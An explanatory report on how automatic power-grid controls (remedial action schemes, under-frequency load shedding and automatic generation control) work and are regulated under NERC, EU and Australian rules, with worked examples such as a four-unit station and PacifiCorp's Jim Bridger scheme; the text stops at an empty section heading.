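# Regulating automatic grid control: remedial action schemes, automatic generation control and automatic load shedding

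## How automatic grid control works and who regulates it

Automatic grid control is the equipment and software that changes how an electric power grid operates without a person approving each action. It disconnects power stations and customers when necessary, and it adjusts the output of generators every few seconds. Utilities have used it for decades because some disturbances are over before an operator could act. In that time, regulators in North America, Europe and Australia have developed rules for approving and testing these systems, investigating their failures and reviewing later changes.

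Engineers decide in advance what a scheme will do and under what conditions, and in many cases an outside reviewer must accept the design before the owner may switch it on. Nobody approves each action as it happens. In some schemes, a control room operator also decides when to arm the scheme by hand, which means making it ready to act when a fault would call for its action.

### Frequency and the balance of power

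A grid stores very little energy in its wires, so power plants have to produce at each moment what customers consume, plus losses. The quickest sign of a mismatch is a change in frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. Frequency should be 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe and Australia. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a training text from the body that writes North America's grid standards, compares each interconnected grid to a single large machine, with all its generators turning in step. Frequency is the speed of that machine. When customers draw more than the plants supply, the missing energy comes from the spinning generators, which slow down and lower the frequency. A surplus speeds the generators up and raises it.

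Small deviations are normal and harmless, but large ones are dangerous because power plants disconnect themselves to avoid damage, as NERC (2019) explained in a petition to its federal regulator. Each disconnection worsens the shortage that caused it.

The time available to rebalance a grid after it loses generation depends partly on the energy stored in its spinning machines, which engineers loosely call inertia. This energy grows with the square of the machines' speed, so if they hold energy E at the normal frequency f and the grid suddenly loses an amount of generation P, frequency at first falls at a rate of P × f / 2E. If a 60 Hz grid with 200,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy loses a 1,500 MW plant, the rate is 1,500 × 60 / 400,000, or about 0.225 Hz per second. With no other response, frequency would be down half a hertz in a little over two seconds. With half the stored energy,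 the same fall would take about one second. Solar, wind and battery plants connect through power electronics and do not necessarily contribute inertia, so a grid that replaces its older plants with them may have less time to rebalance.

The first response comes from governors, devices on individual generators that measure the local frequency and change the plant's output to oppose any deviation, much as cruise control does in a car. A governor is typically set so that a 5% frequency error, which is 3 Hz on a 60 Hz grid, would change output by the generator's full capacity. A 600 MW unit with that setting therefore adds about 20 MW when frequency drops by 0.1 Hz, provided it has the spare capacity. European network codes require this response to begin within 2 seconds and be fully deployed within 30, according to the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU, 2025). Governors can stop frequency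 from falling further, but another control has to return it to normal because the extra power lasts only as long as the deviation does.

Voltage, like frequency, can get out of control. On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power in a 24-second cascade of excessive voltage, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The first loss, 355 MW of generation around Granada, came at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW went at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. By 12:33:21 every alternating-current line to France and Morocco had disconnected. Spanish operators had more shunt reactors, coils that lower voltage, in reserve, but they switched them by hand. About 58% of the reactor capacity was in service at 12:32, and the operators could not connect the rest in time.

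Sudden losses of demand are now a problem too. On 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia with 3.8 GW of load dropped off the grid, the largest such event in the history of PJM, the grid operator there (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). Two months earlier, ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) had passed on a warning that such load reductions happen in seconds and leave little or no room to respond in real time.

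### Three kinds of automation

A remedial action scheme, called a special protection system in older documents, is automation that detects predetermined grid conditions and takes a corrective action that engineers chose in advance. Suppose a 900 MW power station supplies a city over two lines, each able to carry 500 MW. The two lines can carry the full output together, but if one opens, all 900 MW shifts to the other and overloads it. A third line would solve this but would be very expensive. A remedial action scheme can instead monitor both lines and trip at least 400 MW of generation when either opens. The scheme needs to be armed only when the combined flow exceeds 500 MW, because one line can carry anything up to that amount.

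Designers of such a scheme have to foresee the event, but under-frequency load shedding requires less foresight. Relays across the grid measure frequency, and when it falls to a preset value they disconnect a predetermined block of customers within seconds or fractions of a second. If frequency keeps falling, they disconnect another block at the next preset value. European rules call this low frequency demand disconnection. It operates when generation is far short of demand and milder measures have not stopped the decline, regardless of which plant failed or why. It is a last resort, and the customers it disconnects did not cause the shortfall.

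Automatic load shedding works only against a shortage of generation, which it makes up for by disconnecting customers. It operated in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, but ENTSO-E found that it could not stop the blackout because the underlying problem was overvoltage. Disconnecting customers does not lower a voltage that is too high, and can raise it further by reducing the load on the lines.

Automatic generation control runs continuously, not only in emergencies. Typically every two to six seconds, a computer in the control centre collects the frequency, the output of the plants and the flows on the lines to neighbouring areas. From these it calculates the area control error, which is the measured imbalance of that one control area, and signals selected plants to raise or lower their output to correct it. These adjustments return frequency to its target after the governors have steadied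 it. According to NERC, the governors respond roughly 10 to 60 seconds after a disturbance, automatic generation control acts at one to ten minutes, and reserves are redeployed for the next disturbance at ten minutes to hours. Human dispatchers play a real part in the slower stages.

These differences affect what a regulator can check. For a remedial action scheme, a reviewer can go through a list of events and check whether the scheme responds correctly to each. Load shedding has no such list, so planners simulate shortages of various sizes and check whether frequency recovers. Automatic generation control makes thousands of small corrections a day, so a reviewer can learn more from months of records than from any single correction.

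### Dependability and security

Dependability is the certainty that an automatic scheme operates when it should, and security is the certainty that it does not operate when it should not. Security here does not mean protection against hackers, which is called cyber security.

A kitchen smoke alarm shows the trade-off between missed fires and false alarms. Suppose one detector misses 1 fire in 100 and gives a false alarm on 1 evening of cooking in 50, and the owner adds a second. If either detector can sound the alarm, the pair misses hardly any fires, but false alarms nearly double. If both must trigger together, false alarms become rare, but the chance of missing a fire nearly doubles.

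| Wiring | Fires missed, per 10,000 | False alarms, per 10,000 evenings |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 100 | 200 |
| Two, either one sufficient | 1 | 396 |
| Two, both necessary | 199 | 4 |
| Three, any two sufficient | 3 | 12 |

With a fixed amount of equipment, the owner can gain dependability only by giving up security, or the reverse. The arrangement in the last row avoids this trade-off but requires a third detector and some extra logic. Grid engineers use the same arrangement and call it a voting scheme. The figures assume that the detectors err independently, which is not true of three detectors above the same toaster or three relays with the same wrong setting.

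NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the text of the North American standard PRC-012-2, treats a lack of either property as a reliability issue that the owner must resolve before a scheme goes into service. Owners usually achieve dependability through redundancy, but they can also design the scheme to trip more than necessary. If the grid needs to lose 300 MW of load, the owner can arm four blocks of 100 MW, so that if one breaker fails, the other three still disconnect enough. However, if the scheme operates by mistake, 400 MW of customers lose power instead of 300 MW.

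Whether failing to act is worse than acting by mistake depends on the scheme. If load shedding fails during a real collapse, the whole grid can black out, which is a reason to favor dependability. A scheme that trips a large power station by mistake may cause the kind of emergency that other schemes exist to handle.

### Who writes and enforces the rules

North America's grid standards became mandatory in most places only after the blackout of 14 August 2003. The *Reliability Standards Framework* from IESO, Ontario's grid operator, describes mandatory standards as one of the key recommendations made after the blackout, though Ontario had already been enforcing standards through its market rules. In the United States the legal basis is section 215 of the Federal Power Act, under which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation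 (NERC), a not-for-profit, in 2006. NERC develops the standards, which bind American companies once FERC approves them. Six regional entities, including ReliabilityFirst, do much of the monitoring and enforcement. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC submitted to the Department of Energy in 2024, reports over 1,800 registered companies and more than 100 standards.

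FERC can order NERC to draft standards but does not draft them itself. In July 2026 it ordered standards for data centres and other computational loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). By October a draft covering loads of 50 MW or more had passed NERC's industry ballot (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Rules for solar, wind and battery plants went through the same process, and FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) completed one part of it in February.

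FERC can also decline to approve the standards it receives. According to Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, in 2007 FERC would not make the first standards for reviewing remedial action schemes enforceable. It called them "fill in the blank" standards and objected that they gave duties to the wrong bodies. FERC approved the replacement, PRC-012-2, in September 2017, so mandatory national review of these schemes came ten years later than the first drafters had intended.

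The replacement gives the main duties to two organisations. The reliability coordinator reviews each new or functionally modified remedial action scheme before the owner puts it into service. It is the operator with the widest view of a region's grid, including trouble in neighbouring regions. NERC chose it partly because this view helps it spot schemes that would interfere with each other, and partly because it is less likely than the other candidates to have a business interest in the scheme. The planning coordinator, which uses computer models to study the future grid, re-evaluates every scheme at least once every five years because new lines and customers may make a once-correct response wrong. Neither organisation is a regulator, and NERC or the regional entity checks that both comply with the standard. Automatic generation control is the responsibility of another body, the balancing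 authority, which matches supply and demand within one area.

Canada has no equivalent of FERC for this purpose. Natural Resources Canada's *Canada's Electric Reliability Framework* says that each province recognises NERC and decides whether to adopt or modify its standards. According to NERC, the provincial regulator makes the final decision on enforcement in most provinces. OpenEI's *North American Electric Council* lists eight provinces and the Mexican state of Baja California Norte as places where the standards are enforceable.

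In the European Union, the European Commission adopts network codes and guidelines as regulations, which apply directly as law in every member state. ENTSO-E, the association of companies that run the high-voltage grids, does much of the drafting. ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, reviews drafts and decides certain cross-border technical questions, while national regulators approve many of the detailed methods and enforce the rules. Several of these bodies also investigate large failures together. According to the preamble reproduced in WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’*, the panel on the Iberian blackout had 49 members from grid operators, regional coordination centres, ENTSO-E, ACER and national regulators, and its mandate came from Article 15 of Regulation 2017/1485, the guideline on system operation. The panel's task was technical,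 and other authorities are responsible for deciding liability.

Four bodies divide the work in Australia's National Electricity Market, which serves the eastern and southern states. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) makes the rules, and the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the grid under them. The Reliability Panel, which the AEMC appoints from industry, consumer groups and AEMO, sets the frequency operating standard, which specifies how far frequency may stray after various kinds of event and how soon it must return. The Australian Energy Regulator enforces the rules.

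### Learned controllers

All of these arrangements were developed for automation whose logic a person wrote. A learned controller gets its rule for choosing actions from training, on data or in simulation, rather than from an engineer's specification. In the power station example above, the written rule is to trip specified units if either line opens while the combined flow exceeds 500 MW. A learned controller might take the same measurements and calculate how much generation to trip with a neural network, using thousands or millions of numbers set by training. Engineers can run it on any case they think of, but they generally cannot tell from those numbers what it will do in a case they have not run. The definition excludes models that only forecast or advise. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator, describes such decision support, in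 which the model makes recommendations and the operator acts. The definition does cover some of the uses that NERC suggested to the Department of Energy in 2024, including load frequency control, which is the function of automatic generation control, and protection settings that adapt without a person changing them.

If a grid owner wanted to put such a controller in charge of tripping generators or shedding load, some existing practices might carry over with little change because they depend only on what a controller does. Others might not, because they depend on a written rule that a reviewer can inspect or on a list of events the designers anticipated. The questions are which practices belong to each group and what could replace those that fail.

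## Deciding whether a scheme counts as a remedial action scheme

An owner who installs automatic controls on the North American grid must first establish whether they are a remedial action scheme, which depends on what they detect and do. If they are, PRC-012-2 applies and the reliability coordinator must approve the design. The coordinator also decides whether the scheme is limited impact, based on how much harm it could do if it went wrong. That designation relaxes some of the design and testing requirements.

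### Why the name and the definition changed

Until 2017, the same equipment could count as a remedial action scheme in one NERC region but not in another. The "fill in the blank" standards that FERC would not approve in 2007 called for NERC's then eight regions to write their own procedures for reviewing schemes, listing them and reassessing them every five years. NERC had not submitted any of those procedures, according to FERC's account in the Federal Register (2017). Each region still used its own review process, and several used their own definitions, as Henneberg and Erwin recount.

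Some regions called these schemes "special protection systems" and others called them "remedial action schemes". NERC's *Remedial Action Scheme Definition Development* (2014), which explains the drafting team's choices, recommended keeping only the second term. The standards already used "protection system" for relays and their supporting equipment, and a "special" protection system sounded like a type of it. The drafting team also rejected "system integrity protection scheme", the term used by the IEEE, the professional association of electrical engineers, because it includes load shedding on low frequency or low voltage, which separate NERC standards cover. WECC (2021), the regional entity for the western grid, also describes the IEEE term as somewhat broader. More than 40 standards contained "special protection system", and its glossary entry became a cross-reference to "remedial action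 scheme".

Henneberg and Erwin put the number of schemes in North America at 552, using an April 2016 figure for the west and mostly figures from a 2013 report for everywhere else. The western region had 282 of them, just over half, and the northeastern region had 117. Since 2021 each reliability coordinator has had to keep the database for its own area. *Making Full Use of Transmission Capacity* (Levitt, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a presentation to FERC's staff, reports that such schemes have allowed 21,000 MW of new renewable plants to connect in California, while much of the eastern grid is cutting back on them to simplify operations. In 2015, for example, PJM recommended $275 million of transmission upgrades to remove the need for a scheme it had used since 1987. In the west, new requests keep arriving. WECC's agenda for a March meeting (WECC, 2026) included a modification to accommodate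 a new power plant, changes to a scheme that protects two overloaded transformers, and a temporary scheme against another overload.

### The definition

NERC's glossary defines a remedial action scheme as "a scheme designed to detect predetermined System conditions and automatically take corrective actions". The actions may include adjusting or tripping generation, tripping load and reconfiguring the grid, but the list is open-ended. The definition also gives examples of objectives:

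- meeting NERC's own standards
- keeping the grid stable
- keeping voltages acceptable
- keeping power flows acceptable
- limiting the effects of cascading failures or extreme events

This wording took effect on 1 April 2017, and Levitt and colleagues quote the same core sentence from the glossary of February 2026.

"Predetermined" means that engineers have studied the grid beforehand, found a condition that would cause trouble and built the scheme to detect it. NERC's example for conventional equipment is subsynchronous resonance, a damaging exchange of energy between a generator and a line fitted with series capacitors. A relay that measures the oscillation directly is not a remedial action scheme, but a scheme counts as one if it trips the generator when it detects a combination of open lines and loading that studies have shown to be risky. It is less clear how "predetermined" applies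 to a learned controller.

The action must also be automatic. A programmed switching sequence that an operator starts by hand does not count, because the operator decided to use it and can carry out the steps manually if it fails. Arming a scheme by hand does not disqualify it, because the armed scheme still has to detect the event and respond without further instruction.

### The fourteen exclusions

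A definition this broad would cover a lot of ordinary equipment. The old definition had the same problem, since it could apply to voltage regulators and capacitor switches and subject them to redundancy rules that nobody had meant for them. The drafters therefore listed fourteen exclusions, which the table groups by reason.

| Excluded equipment | Reason |
|---|---|
| Relays that isolate short circuits; relays that respond when generators fall out of step; relays that switch off one piece of equipment to save it from damage | Ordinary protection |
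| Under-frequency and under-voltage load shedding by distributed relays | Protection with standards of its own |
| Automatic reclosing of lines | Helps to restore service, with no other corrective action |
| Schemes that switch off a line already open at one end; relays that directly detect subsynchronous resonance | The industry has not historically treated them as remedial action schemes |
| Protection for areas cut off from the main grid | Cannot affect the main grid |
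| Automatic sequences that only an operator can start | The operator makes the decision |
| Voltage and flow controllers that act within one station; controllers that switch devices elsewhere to support a single electronic compensator; remote switching of reactors and capacitors that operators would otherwise do by hand; controls that damp oscillations; generator controls, including governors and automatic generation control | Ordinary regulation |

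Under-frequency load shedding would otherwise fit the definition well, since it detects a preset frequency and trips load. The drafters excluded it because its design raises different problems, which another standard, PRC-006, covers. Its many relays act independently, so one broken relay changes the total load shed only slightly, and it makes more sense to check the whole programme than the effect of a single failure.

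Load shedding triggered by low voltage also has its own standard, PRC-010, but only if the relays are distributed. If a central computer reads the voltages and decides which customers to disconnect, NERC treats the system as a remedial action scheme, even though the same customers may lose power for the same reason. The drafters thought the centralized version had more in common with other remedial action schemes than with a set of independent relays.

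The hardware that runs a scheme does not affect its classification. An energy management system, the main software in a control centre, can run automatic generation control without becoming a remedial action scheme. If the owner also configures it to trip load when a particular line opens, that function is a remedial action scheme, but the rest of the system is not.

Whether a scheme counts depends partly on what it switches. NERC excludes a relay that opens an overloaded line to protect that line. If the relay opens something else to relieve the line, it is reconfiguring the grid, and NERC counts it even if everything happens inside one substation. Private equipment is harder to classify. Levitt and colleagues describe a large customer, such as a data centre, that shares a site with its own generators and has a relay to cut its consumption if one of them fails. Some people call this a remedial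 action scheme, but it is often just called a relay because it monitors and controls private facilities.

Henneberg and Erwin point out that equipment missing from the list of exclusions counts as a remedial action scheme only if it meets the full definition. The drafters considered having owners run studies to classify schemes by their effect on the grid, but decided against it because the studies would take a lot of work and their assumptions would vary between companies. A definition based on design gives quicker and more consistent answers, but it also covers small schemes that could do little harm.

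### Limited impact

The limited impact designation is for those small schemes. A scheme qualifies if neither operating by mistake nor failing to operate could cause or contribute to any of these outcomes:

- cascading, in which one failure sets off others across the grid
- uncontrolled separation of the grid into islands
- angular instability, in which generators fall out of step with each other
- voltage instability or voltage collapse
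- oscillations that do not die away acceptably

The word "contribute" makes the test stricter. Henneberg and Erwin explain that a scheme can fail the test if it is one of several factors in a collapse and the collapse would not have happened without it.

The owner proposes the designation and supplies the studies, and the reliability coordinator makes the final decision. An overload does not automatically rule out the designation. NERC gives the example of a scheme that trips generation or load to relieve an overloaded line. The line may exceed its rating if the scheme fails, and the owner has to show that the harm would stay inside an area identified by earlier studies. The owner also has to show that the grid's frequency and voltage would remain stable if the scheme tripped that generation or load by mistake.

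Two regions already had a similar class. WECC called a scheme a local area protection scheme if its failure to operate would not violate WECC's performance criteria or cause the loss of at least 300 MW of load or 1,000 MW of generation. The Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC) called a scheme Type III if its misoperation or failure would have no significant adverse impact outside the local area. NPCC's definition lists effects such as instability, voltages or line loadings beyond emergency limits, and an unacceptable loss of load, rather than megawatt thresholds. NPCC still has its own criteria for reviewing schemes, and its members approved a revision in October 2025, according to IESO's *Summary of Changes to NPCC Regional Reliability Reference Directory # 7* (2025).

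PRC-012-2 became enforceable on 1 January 2021, according to WECC's *Western Interconnection RAS Review*. Existing schemes in either regional class became limited impact that day without a new decision by the reliability coordinator. WECC's test is weaker than the national one because it covers only a failure to operate, so a western scheme could have qualified even if operating by mistake would do serious damage. The planning coordinator has to check both kinds of error when it re-evaluates a scheme, but the first round of evaluations was not due until 1 January 2026, according to Texas RE (2025), the regional entity for Texas. An old classification could therefore stand for five years before anyone had to compare it with the new test.

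WECC's 300 MW threshold also does not give owners permission to disconnect that much load. When FERC proposed to approve PRC-012-2 in 2017, it pointed to a separate planning standard, TPL-001-4, which caps some load losses at 75 MW after certain events, not counting customers cut off by the fault itself. FERC asked how the regions ensured that their local schemes complied. NERC held that limited impact schemes were not exempt from the planning standard.

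European Union law divides the equipment differently. Article 37 of Regulation 2017/1485, the guideline on system operation, still uses the term "special protection scheme" and gives the main duties to the grid operator that uses one. The operator must ensure that the scheme acts selectively, reliably and effectively, assess the consequences if it malfunctions, and coordinate its settings with neighbouring operators. Article 37 has no limited impact class, so its duties apply to small schemes as well as large ones. A separate network code on emergencies and restoration covers the operator's system defence plan, which includes low frequency demand disconnection and automatic schemes against high frequency and voltage collapse. The code calls all of these "system protection schemes", a grouping closer to the IEEE's broad term than to NERC's definition.

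### Four generating units and two lines

Suppose a power station has four 300 MW units and exports its output over two lines, each able to carry 700 MW. At full output, each line carries 600 MW. If one line opens, the other has to carry all 1,200 MW, which is 500 MW too much. Tripping one unit would still leave 900 MW on the line, so the owner installs a scheme that trips two and reduces the flow to 600 MW. At lower output, tripping one unit may be enough. If each unit is producing 225 MW, for example, tripping one leaves 675 MW. When the combined flow is below 700 MW, one line can carry it all, so the scheme need not be armed.

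This is a remedial action scheme because it detects a predetermined condition, the loss of either line when the combined flow is above 700 MW, and automatically trips generation to keep the flow on the other line acceptable. None of the exclusions applies. The owner could avoid the definition by relying on an overload relay that opens the second line to protect it from damage, but then the grid would lose all 1,200 MW instead of 600 MW.

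To decide whether the scheme is limited impact, the owner has to study both ways it can go wrong. If it trips two units when both lines are healthy, the grid needlessly loses 600 MW. On a 60 Hz grid with 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy stored in its spinning machines, frequency would at first fall by 600 × 60 / 400,000, or 0.09 Hz per second, which leaves time for other plants to respond. On a grid with a tenth of that energy, it would fall by 0.9 Hz per second and be down half a hertz in just over half a second. The scheme might therefore pass this part of the test on the first grid but not on the second.

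If the scheme fails to operate when the station is at full output, the remaining line carries 71% more than its rating. Suppose the studies show that the line's own protection then opens it, the grid loses the whole station, and frequency and voltage recover with no further lines or plants disconnecting. If a mistaken trip is also harmless, the reliability coordinator could designate the scheme as limited impact. The scheme would not have qualified for WECC's old local class, because a loss of 1,200 MW is above that class's threshold for lost generation.

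From here on, we assume the studies show a worse outcome, in which one line is gone, all four units are still running, and the units fall out of step with the rest of the grid. The resulting power swings trip lines elsewhere. The four-unit scheme then does not count as limited impact, even if the grid could easily survive a mistaken trip.

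## Setting limits on what an automatic scheme may do

A remedial action scheme acts before anyone can stop it, so its designers have to set its limits in advance. They decide what it can sense, when to arm it, what triggers it, how much it can disconnect, and what happens when one of its own parts fails. They base most of these decisions on studies of the grid. WECC's *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022) says these studies should identify the arming conditions, the triggering events, the smallest and largest acceptable action for each event, and the time available to act.

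### What the scheme can sense

The scheme for the four-unit power station must measure how much power is flowing and detect whether either line is open. A contact inside each circuit breaker shows whether the breaker is open, but if a maintenance crew isolates the breaker with separate switches and then closes it for a test, the contact indicates that the line is in service when no power can flow. The scheme could look for a loss of current instead, but a healthy line carrying very little power also has very little current. WECC notes that checking the contact against the current can prevent false operations. If time is very short, the scheme can respond to the relay's trip command instead of waiting for the breaker to open, which saves 17 to 80 milliseconds.

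Designers have to assume the worst about anything the scheme does not measure. Suppose each line can carry 700 MW in hot weather but 800 MW in the cold. Without a temperature reading, the scheme has to use the 700 MW limit all year. If one line opens on a cold day and leaves 750 MW on another, the scheme trips a generator that could have kept running. *PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS* (Miller, Schloss and colleagues, 2009) describes this problem at a coal plant in Wyoming that has had a remedial action scheme since the early 1970s. The older, simpler versions tripped generators unnecessarily, so each new version has monitored more of the grid.

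California's grid operator, CAISO, uses more remedial action schemes than any other operator in the west, and its board approved simpler design guidelines for them on 2 February 2023, according to CAISO's *Planning Standards Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines Update*. *Decision on ISO Planning Standards* (Millar, 2023) says schemes should avoid monitoring equipment more than one substation away from where the generation they trip connects to the grid. With limited exceptions, the generation they trip should also be at least 10% effective, meaning that tripping 100 MW takes at least 10 MW off the overloaded equipment. Distant monitoring needs telecommunications, which complicate operation, and tripping distant plants tends to relieve the overload less.

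AES Clean Energy, a developer, objected to the one-substation guideline, and CAISO agreed to relax it where the generation is highly effective and the scheme stays simple to operate. CalWEA, which represents California's wind industry, generally supported simpler designs but warned that the guidelines could affect the cost and timing of projects waiting to connect (CalWEA, 2022). The extra sensing at Jim Bridger is easier to justify because it serves one large plant where every unnecessary trip is expensive.

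### When to arm it

The four-unit scheme needs to be armed when the combined flow exceeds 700 MW. With manual arming, an operator watches the flow and arms the scheme, preferably with software or a written procedure that recommends when to do so. With automatic arming, the scheme itself compares the flow with the threshold. This avoids the risk that a busy operator forgets, but a faulty flow measurement can leave the scheme unarmed. Some schemes have no arming step because they respond to sudden changes in the grid and are always ready.

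Operators need to see separately whether an automatically armed scheme is in service (switched on) and whether it is armed. Suppose a scheme arms itself when the flow passes 700 MW, the station is producing 600 MW, and the control room display shows only "not armed". If the scheme is in service, this is normal. But the display would look the same if a technician had switched the scheme off for a test and forgotten to restore it, and the scheme would still be off when the station reached 1,200 MW that evening. NERC therefore treats these as independent states for automatic arming. With manual arming they may be the same, because the operator can use one switch for both.

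Automatic arming can also interfere with an electricity market. CAISO's market software accounts for the schemes that might trip power plants when it schedules those plants. Millar describes a loop in which the software schedules a plant at high output, calculates that this would trigger a scheme, and lowers its output. The scheme then no longer applies, so the software raises the output again. To avoid this, the guidelines discourage arming that varies with plant output and line flows. They also count each armed plant at its maximum connection capacity, so a 300 MW solar farm uses 300 MW of a scheme's limit even at night.

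### What triggers it

An event-based scheme responds to a specific event, such as the opening of a line. A condition-based scheme responds to a state of the grid, such as an overload, and may do so without identifying the cause. The four-unit scheme is event-based. A condition-based version would trip units whenever the flow on either line stayed above 700 MW, even if the cause was an unforeseen failure elsewhere.

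A condition-based scheme is slower, however, because it has to wait for the condition to appear and, usually, to last long enough to rule out a brief swing. WECC advises that schemes which measure the grid's response and adjust their action to it are usually too slow to prevent instability after a severe disturbance. They work better where a gradual, step-by-step response is acceptable. The four units would fall out of step if the scheme acted too late, so an event-based trigger suits them better.

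Condition-based triggers can also operate in situations that their designers never studied. During the San Diego blackout of September 2011, lines, transformers and generators tripped one after another until a single path carried all the power flowing into the area, according to FERC and NERC (2012). That path overloaded, which triggered a scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant that cut the path and separated San Diego from the grid to the north. The blackout followed within seconds.

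### How much it can disconnect

The minimum action is the least that keeps the grid within its limits. For the four-unit station at full output, that means removing at least 500 MW, or two units. The maximum depends on how much generation the grid can lose at once without a new emergency. In the west, WECC says a scheme should not trip more generation than the region's Resource Loss Protection Criteria unless it also disconnects enough load to cover the excess. That limit is based on the largest loss the grid should be able to withstand. The scheme also should not set off under-frequency load shedding.

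GE Vernova's *Wide Area Special Protection* describes how WECC modelled the loss of two of the three reactors at Arizona's Palo Verde nuclear plant to set guidelines for losing a single block of generation. The reactors originally produced 1,287 MW each, so the modelled loss was 2,574 MW.

The time available limits which equipment can run the scheme. Preventing instability may require action within a few cycles of the alternating current, while an overloaded line may allow several minutes. An energy management system typically reads its data every two to four seconds and needs at least one more scan to send a command. WECC considers such a system suitable only when the response can take at least six to ten seconds.

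### What happens when a part fails

A scheme often measures conditions at one site and trips equipment at another, so it depends on communication channels, which can fail because of problems such as a damaged cable or radio noise. If the four-unit scheme treated a missing signal as an open line, any such failure could trip 600 MW while both lines were healthy. NERC therefore advises that loss of a channel should not cause a false operation. One common method is to send a continuous "guard" tone and switch to a different tone to trip. If both tones disappear, the receiver raises an alarm and does not trip.

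This protects security but reduces dependability, because the scheme cannot operate when its channel has failed. The owner can compensate by adding a second channel on a different route. Designers can make a scheme tolerate the failure of one component in several ways, and the choice affects both security and dependability, for which PRC-012-2 has separate tests.

| Method | At the four-unit station | Main benefit | Main drawback |
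|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate equipment | Two controllers, either of which can trip the units | Dependability | Either controller can also trip them by mistake |
| Two-out-of-three voting | Three controllers, two of which must agree | Security, while still surviving one failed controller | More equipment and logic |
| Backup action | Trip another unit if one fails to disconnect | Dependability | Takes longer |
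| Over-arming | Trip three units when two would be enough | Dependability | Disconnects more than necessary |

Backup action can be too slow for a scheme that has to prevent instability. Ordinary breaker-failure protection opens the surrounding breakers only after one has had time to open and failed to, which adds a delay and may disconnect equipment the grid still needs. NERC also accepts manual backup, but only if operators can finish before equipment exceeds its time-limited ratings.

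WECC lets utilities share some parts between otherwise redundant systems, including a station battery with separately fused circuits and the tower that carries a microwave link. It considers failure of a well-maintained tower too unlikely to plan for, but expects designers to plan for a circuit breaker that fails to open.

### Over-arming the four-unit station

When the flow is 1,200 MW, the loss of a line requires the scheme to trip two units. If one fails to trip, 900 MW remains on a line that can carry only 700 MW. If the owner arms three units instead and one fails to trip, the other two still reduce the flow to 600 MW.

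If each unit independently fails to trip 1 time in 100, the third unit cuts failed operations from 199 in every 10,000 to 3, as in the smoke alarm example. The third unit helps only if the failure affects a single unit. If one controller sends all three trip commands and it fails, no unit trips, so the owner still needs duplicate controllers or some other backup.

Over-arming also makes each operation larger. When everything works, the scheme now trips 900 MW and leaves 300 MW on the line, although 600 MW would have been safe. A false operation also costs 900 MW instead of 600 MW. NERC accepts over-arming only if tripping the full armed amount does not harm reliability in other ways, so the owner has to study several things:

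- **Frequency.** On a 60 Hz grid with 200,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, losing 900 MW makes frequency fall at first by 0.135 Hz per second, compared with 0.09 for 600 MW. On a grid with a tenth of that energy, the rate is 1.35 Hz per second, and the fall may reach the load-shedding relays before other plants can respond.
- **Voltage and flows.** The third unit may have been supporting local voltage, and the power that replaces it may overload lines elsewhere.
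- **Other schemes.** If another scheme relies on tripping the same unit, that unit may already be off when the other scheme needs it.

The studies have to cover a false operation with both lines in service as well as a correct operation with one line out. They should also cover lower output, because the scheme need not always arm three units. When each unit is producing 225 MW, tripping one is enough, so arming two covers a single failure and limits the generation lost in a false operation to 450 MW.

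### The Jim Bridger scheme

The Jim Bridger plant has four 530 MW units and sends most of its power west over three long transmission lines. The lines cross rugged country and have roughly 40 faults a year, but Miller and colleagues report that most require no tripping because the plant is below the arming level for the most common type of fault. For the most severe faults, a unit must be off the grid within five cycles, or 83 milliseconds, of which the scheme itself accounts for 20.

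That leaves no time for elaborate calculations after a fault, so the scheme does them beforehand. Every 200 milliseconds it calculates up to 64 arming levels from power flows, equipment outages and coefficients that engineers derived from studies for each season. For each possible event, it then calculates how much generation to trip:

G = K × (F − A) − X

F is the plant's output or the flow west, A is the arming level for that event, K is a coefficient that usually equals one, and X is the generation the scheme has tripped in the last five seconds. If the flow is 2,200 MW and the arming level is 1,700 MW, the scheme needs to trip 500 MW, and one unit at full output is enough. If a second fault two seconds later raises the total required to 800 MW, the formula subtracts the 530 MW already tripped, so the scheme needs to trip another 270 MW. The scheme stores its planned response to every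 event in a table, which operators can read before an event occurs.

The scheme can trip at most two units in one scan, however large G is. If tripping any available pair would split the plant's connection to the grid in two, it trips only the largest running unit, even if the formula requires more. It also delays its response to the mildest faults because these can develop into worse ones, and if it acted immediately, it might trip one unit and then have to trip two others.

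Two independent systems run the scheme, each with three controllers that vote. The voting provides security, and the second system provides dependability, since either system can trip the units on its own. Stopping the scheme from operating would take four specific simultaneous failures, two in each system. The controllers reject bad data, and the trip contacts stay open unless the scheme has commanded a trip.

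With two duplicate systems, small differences between measuring devices can lead one system to select unit 1 and the other unit 2, and the plant then loses both. In tests, the two systems disagreed quite often. PacifiCorp therefore added a supervisor that compares their planned actions in advance and, if they differ, normally lets only the system with healthier equipment act. If the whole scheme is unavailable, operators have to reduce the plant's output to 1,300 MW.

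*Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2021) describes how the scheme later had to accommodate new wind farms. The limit on the western path stayed at 2,400 MW, but the scheme could now trip up to 627 MW of wind as well as two coal units. The wind farms are farther away, so tripping them has less effect. In one simulated fault, tripping 627 MW of wind gave much the same voltages as tripping 497 MW of coal. The engineers settled on a factor of 1.3, so the scheme trips 130 MW of wind in place of every 100 MW of coal.

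### Limits on automatic generation control

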